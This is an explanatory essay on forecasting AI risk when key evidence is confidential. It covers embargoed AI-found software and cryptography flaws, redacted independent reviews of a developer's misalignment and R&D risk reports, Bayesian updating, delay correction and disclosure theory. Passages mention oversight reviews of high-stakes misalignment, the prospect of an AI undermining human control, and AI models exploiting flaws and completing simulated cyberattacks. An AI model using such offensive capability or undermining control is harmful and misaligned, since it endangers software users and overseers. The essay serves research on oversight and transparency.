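# Forecasting AI risk when the key evidence is confidential

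## What evidence about AI is kept confidential, and why?

Forecasters of AI risk estimate how likely AI systems are to gain dangerous abilities and what harm may follow. They work mainly from capability evidence, meaning test results, incidents and discoveries that show what a system can do. Much of this evidence is confidential. A contract, an embargo, a law or the holder's own choice can keep forecasters from seeing it.

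On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies named no algorithm and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They had consulted the US government closely on what to disclose and when, and they said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public. Anyone who had already estimated the probability of AI systems breaking widely used encryption now had to revise that estimate based on a five-paragraph statement.

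### What developers know and policymakers do not

AI developers know what data they trained a model on, what safety problems they found during development and how the model did in internal tests, but they never share much of this outside the company. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review of the science written with guidance from more than 100 experts, lists this gap in knowledge between developers and outsiders, which economists call information asymmetry, among the main obstacles to managing AI risk.

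Outsiders also cannot easily gather this evidence themselves. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so independent scientists cannot build their own to examine. Bengio and colleagues point out that leading companies also have internal systems more capable than anything they sell, so even a thorough test of the public product may be a test of an older model.

The same review describes an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers may entrench measures that do not work if they act early, or leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive data. Confidentiality weakens the case for waiting, which makes sense if researchers have yet to produce the evidence but much less sense if a company already has it and nobody plans to release it.

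*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) found "systemic opacity in key areas": how companies acquire data, their safety and security practices, pre-deployment testing, and the effects of their models after release. Developers have published more since then, but the cases below are all from 2026.

### Six things that keep evidence private

| What keeps it private | Who holds it | How long, usually | What outsiders see meanwhile |
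|---|---|---|---|
| Embargo on a software flaw | The finder and the software's maker | Weeks or months, until a fix or a deadline | Nothing, or word that a fix is coming |
| NDA with a tester | The developer and the tester | Until an agreed report, sometimes for good | A report, perhaps with redactions, or no sign of the test |
| Trade secret | The developer | As long as it has commercial value | Summaries and rounded figures |
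| Information hazard | The finder, often a government too | Until defences are ready, or indefinitely | A conclusion without the method |
| Government classification | Officials and cleared contractors | Years or decades | Official notices, sometimes leaks |
| Use only inside a company | The developer's staff | Until release, a report or an incident | Passing references to stronger models |

These overlap. For example, the cryptography findings came from models in internal use and were an information hazard, and government officials had a say in their release.

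An embargo is an agreement to keep a finding private until a set date or event. In coordinated disclosure, for example, whoever finds a flaw reports it privately to the people who can fix it, and publishes after the fix or a deadline. Embargoes are the easiest of the six for forecasters to deal with, because the evidence usually comes out, though late. But the number of serious flaws an AI system has found is itself evidence of its capabilities, and the details stay private while the flaws are under embargo.

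Outside experts who red-team AI systems, deliberately probing them for dangerous abilities or failures, often work under a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), which limits what they may disclose. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers grant access to non-public information through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

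METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, publishes the terms of its reviews. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed that Anthropic could veto their text or redact any part of it, though it redacted nothing. Sixteen days later, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on terms that let it reveal whether Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The first reviewers had seen only the company's internal risk report, while the later assessment drew on extensive private data. The lack of redactions in the first review therefore probably reflects shallower access rather than greater candour.

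The material that Anthropic cut was mostly trade secrets, which have no fixed end date and last as long as the information is valuable and its owner protects it. Meanwhile, public statements can be accurate and still leave the wrong impression. In August 2026 Anthropic reported publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, in which the company's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a speed-up above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. Both "less than two" and "about two" describe 1.97 accurately, but readers would draw different conclusions from them.

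An information hazard is a risk that comes from true information becoming known. Developers already withhold details of how they think someone might use a model to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, as Brundage and colleagues note, and there is no obvious date on which that knowledge becomes harmless. In cryptography, the line between what is safe and unsafe to publish is clearer. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) openly described two attacks. One weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and the other worked on a simplified form of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither affected any system in production. Four months later, when the weaknesses were in cryptography that people rely on, the company published almost nothing about them. That is defensible, but it means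 that forecasters who learn from published attacks learn mostly from harmless ones.

Governments can classify evidence, which makes disclosing it unlawful. In the United States, Executive Order 13526 of 2009 set the default term at ten years and the usual maximum at 25, much longer than the period most AI forecasts cover. Outsiders must then rely on official notices, which may conflict. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026), three federal bodies reported on 2 December 2026 that the cryptography discoveries posed no immediate and widespread threat. The National Security Agency, one of the three, called the same discoveries "a significant threat" in its own notice that day.

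The remaining case is models that only a company's staff or a few chosen customers can use. In September 2026, OpenAI told the public that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold and that only trusted testers would at first get its strongest cybersecurity capabilities, as Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported. OpenAI had reason to explain this because Astra was about to go on sale. A company has no such reason when it doesn't plan to sell a model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scores developers' published safety policies, quotes one that promised summaries of capability reports, without sensitive details, "when we deploy a model". Under that wording, a model used only inside the company would not trigger a public summary. The policy also promised to share evaluation results with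 government entities, which would then know more than the public.

### Good reasons and self-interested ones

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for not publishing everything: some information could help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. The first reason protects the public and the second protects the company, but they are usually hard to separate. Anthropic described its cuts to METR's assessment as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Both a shareholder and someone worried about a reckless race could endorse that aim, so an outsider cannot tell from the phrase which concern motivated the cuts.

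Companies can also have mixed motives for keeping training data confidential. Bengio and colleagues accept that secrecy may protect intellectual property and make models more secure, but add that it can conceal the use of copyrighted or unlicensed material. A developer can reasonably fear that information given to outside assessors will leak to competitors, but it may also fear what the assessors will find. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, list the worry that a review will uncover improprieties and create legal or reputational trouble. They also note that courts may be able to compel disclosure of internal documents once a company has shared them.

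Financial interests add to the pressure for confidentiality, since both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public in 2026. Their chief executives promised evaluators editorial freedom in September, but by October two people familiar with the talks had told Reuters that the companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, 2026). The negotiations were moving quickly, so the final terms may differ. According to a separate source, the intellectual property a lab most wants to protect can overlap with the information an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk, a problem that will outlast the negotiations. OpenAI signed up four outside assessors on 16 November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) praised the choice of assessors but complained that the arrangement fell short of the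 employee-level access that the company's chief executive had pledged.

The party with self-interested reasons for keeping evidence confidential generally also decides whether to disclose it. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) observe in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that frontier companies largely control what gets assessed, who runs the tests, who pays, what gets disclosed and how people interpret it.

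Brundage and colleagues would accept much of this secrecy, because many safety details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret, and companies in other industries routinely show auditors records that they don't publish. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the science of losing control of AI is too young for this approach. Financial auditors have settled methods, she argues, but nobody has a settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and safety standards cannot be developed from judgments that nobody else can inspect. METR's experience lends her some support, because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and the redactions kept the public from arguing for a different one.

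How much confidentiality hinders forecasting depends on what is withheld. A forecaster rarely needs the working details of an attack, only how severe it is and how hard it was to find, and a company can often release those safely. But if a company withholds its figure for how much AI speeds up research, forecasters have very little to reason from.

### Bayes' rule in odds

The standard rule for revising a probability takes its name from Thomas Bayes, an eighteenth-century English minister. The probability that someone gives a claim before seeing new evidence is the prior, and the probability afterwards is the posterior. The rule is simplest in odds:

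posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. For a claim H and evidence E, the same rule in symbols is:

P(H | E) / P(not H | E) = [P(H) / P(not H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not H)]

The vertical bar means "given". The proof starts from two expressions for the probability that H and E both hold, P(H) × P(E | H) and P(E) × P(H | E). Setting these equal gives one equation, and doing the same for not-H gives another. Dividing the first equation by the second cancels P(E).

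Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance (odds of 1 to 4) that a developer's unreleased model can find serious flaws in widely used software without human help. The developer then delays the release and cites security. The forecaster judges that such a delay had a 40% chance of happening if the model can do this and a 10% chance if it can't, a likelihood ratio of 4. Multiplying the original odds by 4 gives 4 to 4, or a 50% chance.

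The size of the update depends only on the ratio of the two chances, so chances of 4% and 1% would have changed the forecaster's probability just as much. A ratio of 1 leaves the probability unchanged, even if the news is dramatic, and a ratio below 1 lowers it. For example, with a ratio of one quarter, the same forecaster would drop from 20% to about 6%. Forecasters can multiply the ratios from separate pieces of evidence, but each ratio must reflect only what that piece adds to the earlier ones, so ten newspapers repeating one press release count as one piece of evidence.

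The common mistake with confidential evidence is to use the secret finding as E. That finding might have a likelihood ratio of 1,000 for the people who have read it, but an outsider has seen only an announcement, a redaction or a blank. The likelihood ratio for that observation depends on the developer's habits as well as on the model. If a company delays half its releases for "security" regardless of what its models can do, a delay has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the forecaster should keep the estimate at 20%.

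### Three situations for an outsider

Charnock and colleagues set out four ways to handle the findings of an outside review: publish nothing about it, state that it took place, publish a summary, or publish a detailed report. Under the first three, the public either doesn't know about the review, knows only that it took place, or knows its findings only in summary.

Sometimes the public knows that a result exists but not its content. The cryptography statement is one example. Another is METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on a private version of the company's report. METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold. To judge how serious an undisclosed finding is, a forecaster has to list its possible contents,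 from mild to grave, and estimate how likely each would have been to lead to the published announcement. If a mild finding and a grave one would have led to the same wording, the announcement doesn't change the odds between them.

In other cases the public knows that somebody ran a test but not the result, as when the only disclosure is that a review took place. The missing result is evidence, because someone could have published it and did not. How strong this evidence is depends on how often that developer publishes good results compared with bad ones.

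In the hardest case, the public does not know that a test took place, so the forecaster has no event to use as E. A month without news looks the same whether a company found nothing or found something and kept quiet. The forecaster can only set the prior to allow for such cases, using whatever is known about how often important findings have surfaced months after they were made. Anthropic and OpenAI made their cryptography discoveries "in recent months", and the government's first public notice came on 2 December. A forecast about encryption written that autumn could not have included those discoveries, but it could have allowed for findings that no outsider had heard of.

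## How do embargoes on software flaws delay what the public learns?

Most people who find software flaws publish them on a timetable, and a forecaster who knows the timetable can estimate how many are still unpublished. This became important in April 2026, when Anthropic announced that an unreleased model had found thousands of serious flaws but that the company could discuss only about 1% of them.

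### From discovery to publication

When an AI model does the searching, coordinated disclosure usually has six steps:

1. The model reads a program's code, runs the program and produces a candidate, which is a crash or a suspected flaw.
2. A security researcher tries to reproduce the candidate and, if it is real, rates its severity.
3. The finder reports the flaw privately to the maintainers, the people who look after the software.
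4. The maintainers write a fix, called a patch, and release it.
5. The flaw gets a public identifier: a CVE number from an international catalogue of flaws, a GHSA number from the code-hosting site GitHub, or both.
6. The finder publishes the technical details once users have had time to install the patch.

A count of public identifiers misses flaws that have not yet been patched. It also misses some patched flaws, which never get an identifier because the maintainers don't publish an advisory. The word "disclosed" can add to the confusion, because Anthropic counts a flaw as disclosed when it tells the maintainers rather than when it tells the public, as Coopersmith (2026) pointed out to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*.

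### Deadlines and exceptions

Software makers have little reason to hurry if they alone choose the publication date. Google researchers let them choose it for over a decade, and many fixes took more than six months while some never came, according to the policy FAQ of Project Zero (2019), Google's team for finding flaws in widely used software. Project Zero now sets a 90-day deadline. Of the 1,927 flaws it reported between February 2015 and July 2025, software makers fixed 1,629 within 90 days and another 238 within a 14-day grace period, or 97% in total.

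The table compares Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy* with Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*. Anthropic's new deadlines start in 2027. Garrity quoted the older terms in June 2026 in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*.

| | Project Zero | Anthropic, reports made before 2027 | Anthropic, reports made from 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
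| Time to fix before publication | 90 days | 90 days | 30 days for critical and high severity, 45 for the rest |
| Possible extension | 14 days | 14 days | 14 days |
| Usual wait between patch and full details | 30 days | 45 days | 30 days |

Project Zero's deadline is much firmer than Anthropic's. Nearly all Project Zero reports become public by day 120, with or without a patch, and it has made exceptions in only 10 of 2,103 cases. One of them, for the processor flaws Spectre and Meltdown, ran to 216 days. Anthropic only "aims" to meet its deadlines and reserves the right to adjust them. If a finding affects many projects, as a weakness in a common encryption method presumably would, the company tries to give every maintainer the support they need before it publishes, and it sets no date for that. So the flaws that matter most to a forecast of AI risk are likely to stay private the longest.

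In July 2025, Google's Project Zero began a trial in which it announces that a report exists before anyone has fixed the flaw. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, it names the software's maker, the product, the date of the report and the deadline (Willis, 2025). It was still updating its public list in 2026. The trial also covers Big Sleep, Google's AI system for finding flaws, so forecasters can count Big Sleep's discoveries almost as they happen, though they can't tell how serious each one is. Anthropic reveals less. It publishes a hash commitment for each finding in a public ledger, adds a severity rating once the report has gone out, and names the project only when the disclosure window closes.

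Willis called the early notice "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers". That was reasonable in 2025, but a product's name is more useful to an attacker whose AI model can cheaply search all of that product's code. Anthropic may therefore have a stronger reason to withhold names than Google had.

### What Anthropic claimed in April 2026

The launch announcement, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), introduced Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company did not plan to release generally. It also announced a programme of the same name that gave the model to about 50 organisations so they could repair important software before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic said the model had already found thousands of high-severity flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

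In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) described a few of these in detail. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it over the network. Mythos Preview found the flaw in a search of a thousand runs that cost less than $20,000 in total. They also tested whether the model could turn known flaws in the Firefox browser into exploits, which are working attacks. It succeeded 181 times, while Anthropic's earlier model Opus 4.6 had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. The test left out Firefox's sandbox, the barrier that would normally contain such an attack.

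Outsiders could check very little of this. More than 99% of the flaws had no patch yet, so Carlini and colleagues withheld the details and acknowledged that this made some of their claims hard to verify. Human contractors reviewed 198 reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them. Anthropic extrapolated from this sample to thousands of other flaws. Garrity, a researcher at the security firm VulnCheck, found it odd that the company's post mentioned only one CVE. The partner organisations knew more, but confidentiality agreements limited what they could share. Tech Brew reported that the partners had requested these agreements and that Anthropic loosened the terms in May.

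### The sceptics

Security expert Bruce Schneier and David Lie wrote in *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, an essay on Schneier on Security, that the public had seen only "a highlight reel". They asked how often the model raised false alarms. The 198 reports showed how well the model rated flaws, but not how much of its unfiltered output was wrong. A tool that produces thousands of false alarms still needs skilled people to sort through them.

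Ten days after the announcement, a reader commenting below the essay went further, arguing that without a flood of patches for critical CVEs there was no evidence for Anthropic's claims. With a 90-day disclosure deadline, few of the flaws would have been public by then whether Anthropic was right or wrong, so the shortage of CVEs had a likelihood ratio close to 1.

Other sceptics doubted that Mythos Preview was unusual. Schneier and Lie noted that the security company Aisle had reproduced many of the published examples with smaller public models. *Claude Mythos & Project Glasswing Independent Security Assessment* (2026), by flyingpenguin, described a run that took two minutes, cost $0.75 and produced eight findings, two of which matched Anthropic's examples. It advised companies to ignore model-generated counts and ask for verified CVEs with fixes. That is sound advice for buyers, but it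 would leave forecasters months behind.

Reproductions like these have an advantage, because anyone repeating a published example knows there is something to find. The flyingpenguin match also covered only finding flaws, not exploiting them. Carlini and colleagues had already written that Opus 4.6 was extremely competent at finding flaws and much worse at exploiting them. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reported that some open-source models were finding bugs about as well as Mythos, which had built eight working exploits from 18 Firefox patches. The cheap reproductions are therefore strong evidence against the idea that only Mythos could find such flaws, but they do very little to weaken the claim about exploits.

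Anthropic had more trouble with curl, a data-transfer tool that comes with Windows and macOS. Mythos reported five flaws in it, and curl's maintainers confirmed one. Three others were false alarms and one was an ordinary bug. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, concluded in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) that the hype had been "primarily marketing". Some experts responded by attributing the short list to curl's mature code rather than the model's limits, according to OffSeq's *Claude Mythos Finds Only One Curl Vulnerability*. That might explain why Mythos reported so few flaws but not why most of the reports were wrong, although five is a very small sample.

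### What later evidence confirmed and corrected

Anthropic reported more about false alarms in its 22 May update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). By then reviewers, nearly all from six outside firms, had checked 1,752 findings that the model rated high or critical. They judged 90.6% to be real flaws and 62.4% to be real flaws of high or critical severity. By 2 November the firms had reviewed 6,376 findings of all severities and confirmed 94.2%, according to Anthropic's disclosure dashboard (2026).

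So about one in 17 reviewed findings was a false alarm. However, the firms work for Anthropic, and according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the confirmed share includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers won't fix. The company also prioritises findings that look severe, so the roughly 28,000 candidates that nobody has reviewed or reported could be of lower quality.

The severity ratings held up less well. About five months after the launch, Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared the findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Anthropic attributes the gap to project-specific rules that maintainers often apply and Claude cannot see. That may well be right, but a headline count of "high-severity" flaws based on Claude's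 ratings was probably still too high by the maintainers' standards.

The best confirmation came from organisations that fixed their own software. Mozilla, Firefox's maker, repaired 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. Mozilla may also have searched harder the second time, so the model may not account for all of the difference. Quartz (2026) reported that both Mozilla and the security company Palo Alto Networks said their standard processes could not have found so many flaws. The UK's AI Security Institute separately tested whether models could carry out attacks, and found that Mythos Preview was the first to complete both of the institute's simulated multistep cyberattacks.

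### The dashboard as data

Schneier was still unconvinced in June. In Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) he wrote that almost none of the flaws had patches and that there was "something fishy about the data". The dashboard lets outsiders examine this:

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
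| Flaws with a patch that Anthropic knows of | 97 | 629 |
| Patched flaws with a public identifier | 88 | No comparable figure |

A forecaster who counted public identifiers on 22 May would have found 88 of the 1,596 reports, or about 5.5%, and less than 0.4% of all the candidates.

Anthropic changed what it counted before reporting 733 identifiers in November, so the large increase is not a reliable measure of improvement. The new total covers flaws with and without patches, and it counts a flaw twice if it has both a CVE and a GHSA number. It includes 230 CVE records, fewer than 100 of which were public.

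In May, Anthropic gave three explanations for the shortage of patches: the reports were still early in their 90-day window, some maintainers had released patches without an advisory, and the people who fix software had too much to do. By November, the window could no longer explain the shortage, because every report in the May total was at least 164 days old. Even if all 629 patches were for those reports, they would cover only 39% of them. By comparison, software makers fixed 97% of Project Zero's reports within 104 days.

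Part of that gap may come from the quality of the reports. By May, 1,129 of the 1,596 had gone straight to maintainers, at their request, without an independent check. In November, Anthropic also found that many of its reports were duplicates and lowered its totals, so the May figure was probably too high. But maintainers were clearly overloaded, since several had asked the company to slow down.

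Anthropic's own record-keeping also added delay. In July, VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) reported that more than 150 findings had passed their disclosure deadline, while the ledger had not grown since its launch. After Anthropic updated the ledger in late August, Garrity counted 202 fixed findings in it, but the dashboard showed 421. Some of the missing fixes may have been too recent to disclose there. Garrity suspected that AI had helped compile the records and that nobody had checked them properly.

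### How to correct for reporting delay

Epidemiologists have a similar problem with recent cases of a disease, many of which doctors have yet to report. The usual correction divides the recent count by the share of cases that normally appear after the same interval:

estimated total = n / F(d)

Here n is the number of flaws from a given period that are public so far, and F(d) is the share that normally becomes public within d days of the report. The forecaster estimates F(d) from older reports whose outcomes are already known, and applies it separately to each month's reports. The figures in this example are invented:

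| When the finder reported the flaws | Public so far | Share normally public by now | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three months ago | 60 | 80% | 75 |
| Two months ago | 30 | 40% | 75 |
| Last month | 8 | 10% | 80 |

The raw counts suggest that discoveries have collapsed, from 60 to 8. After the correction they are steady.

The newest estimate is also the least certain. If each of N flaws independently has a chance F of being public, the number of public flaws has a variance of N × F × (1 − F). Dividing that number by F to estimate N gives a standard deviation of √(N × (1 − F) / F). This is about 27 for last month's estimate of 80 flaws, compared with about 4 for the estimate of 75 from three months ago. The true number for last month could easily be 50 or 110.

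Dividing the 88 in Anthropic's May figures by 5.5% recovers the total of roughly 1,600 reports. But a forecaster would have needed to know the 5.5% beforehand, and nobody had a record of how quickly volunteer maintainers publish flaws that an AI system reports in bulk. Project Zero's record would have been a natural substitute. Software makers fixed 84.5% of the flaws it reported within 90 days, and dividing 88 by 84.5% gives 104 reports, about one-fifteenth of the true number. Many of Anthropic's reports were much newer than 90 days, which explains some of the error, but the November figures show that F was also far lower.

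If F is unknown, comparing periods at the same age is safer. VulnCheck did this by counting only flaws that attackers had exploited within 31 days of publication. It found roughly 200 in the first half of 2026, compared with 196 in its 2024 figures and 194 in its 2025 figures, so there was no sign yet of AI causing a surge in early attacks. This method shows the trend without estimating the total, but it still assumes that the delay has not changed.

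### When the correction fails

Dividing by F works only if new flaws become public at the same rate as old ones. They may not, partly because some organisations can fix flaws much faster than others. In its May update, Anthropic reported that business customers had patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks with another of its models, mostly because they were repairing their own code. Volunteers working through coordinated disclosure had patched 97.

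Suppose well-staffed projects publish 80% of their flaws within two months and volunteer projects publish 10%. If half of past reports went to each group, F, the share published within two months, is 45%. If AI systems now send four-fifths of their reports to volunteers, the true share drops to 24%, and a forecaster who keeps dividing the published count by 45% will estimate just over half of the real total. Calculating F separately for each kind of project would fix this, but the forecaster would need to know which projects received the reports, and Anthropic's ledger omits that until the disclosure window closes.

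Quick fixes can also distort F. Anthropic said in May that high- and critical-severity bugs took two weeks to patch on average. Maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 such bugs reported to them, and the average presumably covered only those 75, leaving out slower cases that were still unpatched. A forecaster who took two weeks as the normal delay would have expected most of the flaws to be public by June.

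The order in which flaws are published affects how capable an AI system looks, as well as the count. If the easy ones come out first, the public examples will make the system look less capable than it is. Urgency can have the opposite effect. Stenberg (2026) announced that curl would bring its next release forward to 14 October because of one high-severity flaw, and would publish 21 less serious ones with it. The previous release had fixed nine. Some of that increase may reflect better AI tools, but curl's maintainers had also refused all vulnerability reports in July to get some rest, and Stenberg had expected a queue to build up. Large companies publish in batches too. CyberScoop reported that Microsoft's July update covered a record 622 flaws, up from 206 in June, but those totals do not show when the flaws were found.

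AI can also lengthen the queue, which lowers F while the forecaster is still using the old value. In June, Garrity estimated that Anthropic would need about 2.4 years to work through its candidates at the pace of its first 60 days, roughly 27 reports a day. Between 22 May and 2 November the number of reports rose by about 21 a day, though that figure is slightly too low because duplicates were removed. Over the same period Anthropic added 14,947 candidates and 3,491 reports, more than four candidates for every report. Not every candidate is a real flaw, but when a queue is growing this fast, the corrected count is best treated as a minimum.

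Waiting also gives other people time to find the same flaws. Garrity identified 18 cases in which maintainers had patched a flaw before Anthropic reported it to them. Such a flaw may enter the public record under another finder's name or with no mention of AI. If so, forecasters who correct for the delay will still not count it among the flaws the model found.

The error may reverse from January 2027, when Anthropic's deadlines will fall from 90 days to 30 or 45. If the company keeps to them, a larger share of its findings will be public after any given interval. A forecaster still using the 2026 values of F would then divide by too small a number and mistake faster publication for a surge in discoveries.

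## What can an outsider infer when a developer says nothing?

Forecasters can correct for delay only when findings are eventually published. If a developer tests a model and never publishes the result, forecasters have to decide whether the silence is evidence and, if so, what it suggests.

In a well-known economic model, outsiders learn as much from silence as they would from a full report. AI developers rarely meet all of the model's assumptions, so what a forecaster should conclude from silence depends on which ones fail.

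### The unravelling argument

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, asked what buyers should believe about a seller who knows more than they do. In his example, the seller offers boxes of apples. Buyers can see that a box holds at most 100 apples, and they know that the seller has the exact count. The seller may say nothing, or something vague like "at least six", but may not lie. A buyer who hears "at least six" should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven and charged more. By the same reasoning, a buyer should conclude that a seller who says nothing has an empty box.

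We can replace the apples with a safety score from 0 to 100, assuming that all scores are equally likely and that each developer wants outsiders to believe its score is high. If every developer stayed silent, outsiders would assume the average, 50. Any developer with a score above 50 would gain by publishing. Once those developers had published, the silent ones would average 25, so everyone between 25 and 50 would gain by publishing too. That would lower the average to 12.5, and so on, until only a developer with a score of zero had no reason to publish. Economists call this process unravelling.

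The argument has five premises:

1. The developer has a result, and outsiders know it has one.
2. Publishing costs the developer nothing.
3. The developer can be vague or silent but cannot lie.
4. Everyone knows which results the developer would like outsiders to believe.
5. Outsiders reason correctly about silence, and the developer expects them to.

In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) reached the same result with what he called a persuasion game. A salesman has several pieces of data about a product and can show or conceal each one, but can't falsify any. The buyer then decides how much to buy. In equilibrium, where neither side would gain by acting differently, the buyer assumes that anything missing is unfavourable, so the salesman reveals everything that matters.

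In another equilibrium, the buyer ignores every report and the salesman says nothing useful. Milgrom dismissed it because a real buyer would not ignore precise information. It is less far-fetched with AI. If customers and investors don't read safety reports, a developer loses nothing by leaving a result out, and forecasters can infer very little from the omission.

Grossman asked whether governments need to compel disclosure or only ban lying. If all five premises held for AI, a ban on lying would be enough, and forecasters could assume that every unpublished test had the worst possible result.

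### Costs, doubts and partial reports

In 1983 the accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia worked out what happens when disclosure harms whoever discloses. Suppose publishing a safety score hurts a developer as much as losing 10 points, perhaps because the report would help competitors. A developer with a score of 20 ends up with the equivalent of 10 if it publishes. If it stays silent, outsiders give it the average score of the silent developers, which is also 10. So developers above 20 publish and those below 20 don't. Silence is still bad news, but it now suggests a score of about 10 instead of zero. If the harm equals 30 points, the cut-off rises to 60 and the silent developers average 30. At 50 points nobody publishes, so outsiders learn nothing from silence.

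The cost of disclosure can also fall over time. Zhu points out in lecture slides on Verrecchia's model that commercially sensitive information may become less sensitive as it ages. The cut-off for disclosure then falls too, which might explain why companies delay some accounting figures. Silence about an old model is therefore worse news than silence about a new one, as long as commercial secrecy was the reason for it. Information hazards are different, because the harm from publishing is greatest for the most alarming results and may not lessen for years.

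Milgrom's argument also assumes that the buyer can tell when the salesman is holding something back. He noted that this assumption was extreme and left the alternative for others to explore. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would not affect their firm's future earnings. In his model, investors don't know whether the manager has any information to disclose, so a manager who withholds bad news can look like one who has nothing to disclose.

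The effect on the safety scores is large. Suppose there is an 80% chance that a developer has a result, and that publishing is free. The cut-off is then about 31. Of all developers, 20% are silent because they have no result, and their models' scores average 50. Another 25% are silent because their result is below 31, and their scores average about 15. The two groups together average about 31, so a developer with that score gains nothing by publishing. The cut-off is 41 if the chance of a result is only 50%, and 9 if it is 99%. At 100%, the full unravelling returns.

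In this model, proof that a test took place is enough to make a developer disclose the result. That is a good argument for a public register of tests, even one without findings. A register would work less well for results that are costly or dangerous to publish, since developers would still have a reason to withhold them.

Some people disclose evidence even when they could pretend to have none. Gao and Lu (2024) modelled an investor who takes a position in a company's shares, decides what to disclose about the company, and then closes the position. The investor always discloses the initial evidence, even though the market doesn't know whether the investor has any. This is probably because an investor can bet on either good or bad news and profit once the market learns of it. A company manager can't easily do that. Independent security researchers are probably more like the investor, because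 they build their reputations on what they find. An outsider should therefore be able to infer more from their silence about an AI model than from the developer's silence, unless they have signed an NDA.

A developer may also publish only some of its results. Milgrom considered a buyer who can take in only a few facts and a salesman who shows the most favourable ones. The buyer should assume that the rest are no better than the worst one shown. Suppose outsiders know that a developer ran ten safety tests, and it publishes six scores of 96, 94, 92, 90, 88 and 80, which average 90. If it chose its six best scores, each missing score is at most 80, so the average of all ten is at most 86. If the missing scores average 60, the overall average is 78.

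Outsiders can't check some claims, so a developer can make them whether or not they are true. Grossman showed that a warranty can take the place of proof, because buyers will assume the worst of a seller who offers less than a full warranty. A developer could similarly accept liability for harm its model causes. Its willingness to do so might be informative about the risk of ordinary failures, but it would reveal little about catastrophic risk, because no company could pay for a catastrophe.

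### Two developers, two meanings of silence

The remaining premise is that everyone knows what the developer wants outsiders to believe. A grocer always wants buyers to expect more apples. An AI developer may want regulators to think its model is harmless and investors to think it is powerful. A model that can break into computers would alarm the regulators and impress the investors.

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that a new model has a dangerous capability, and an 80% chance that its developer has tested for it. The test is always accurate, and the developer is equally likely to run it whether or not the model is dangerous. One kind of developer plays down danger, publishing 40% of alarming results and 90% of reassuring ones. Another kind advertises its model's abilities, publishing 90% of alarming results but only 20% of reassuring ones, which make the model look weak.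 The table shows what would happen with 1,000 such models from each kind of developer.

| | Plays down danger | Advertises strength |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models | 300 | 300 |
| Dangerous models tested | 240 | 240 |
| Alarming results published | 96 | 216 |
| Dangerous models with nothing published | 204 | 84 |
| Harmless models | 700 | 700 |
| Harmless models tested | 560 | 560 |
| Reassuring results published | 504 | 112 |
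| Harmless models with nothing published | 196 | 588 |
| Chance that a model with nothing published is dangerous | 204 / 400 = 51% | 84 / 672 = 12.5% |

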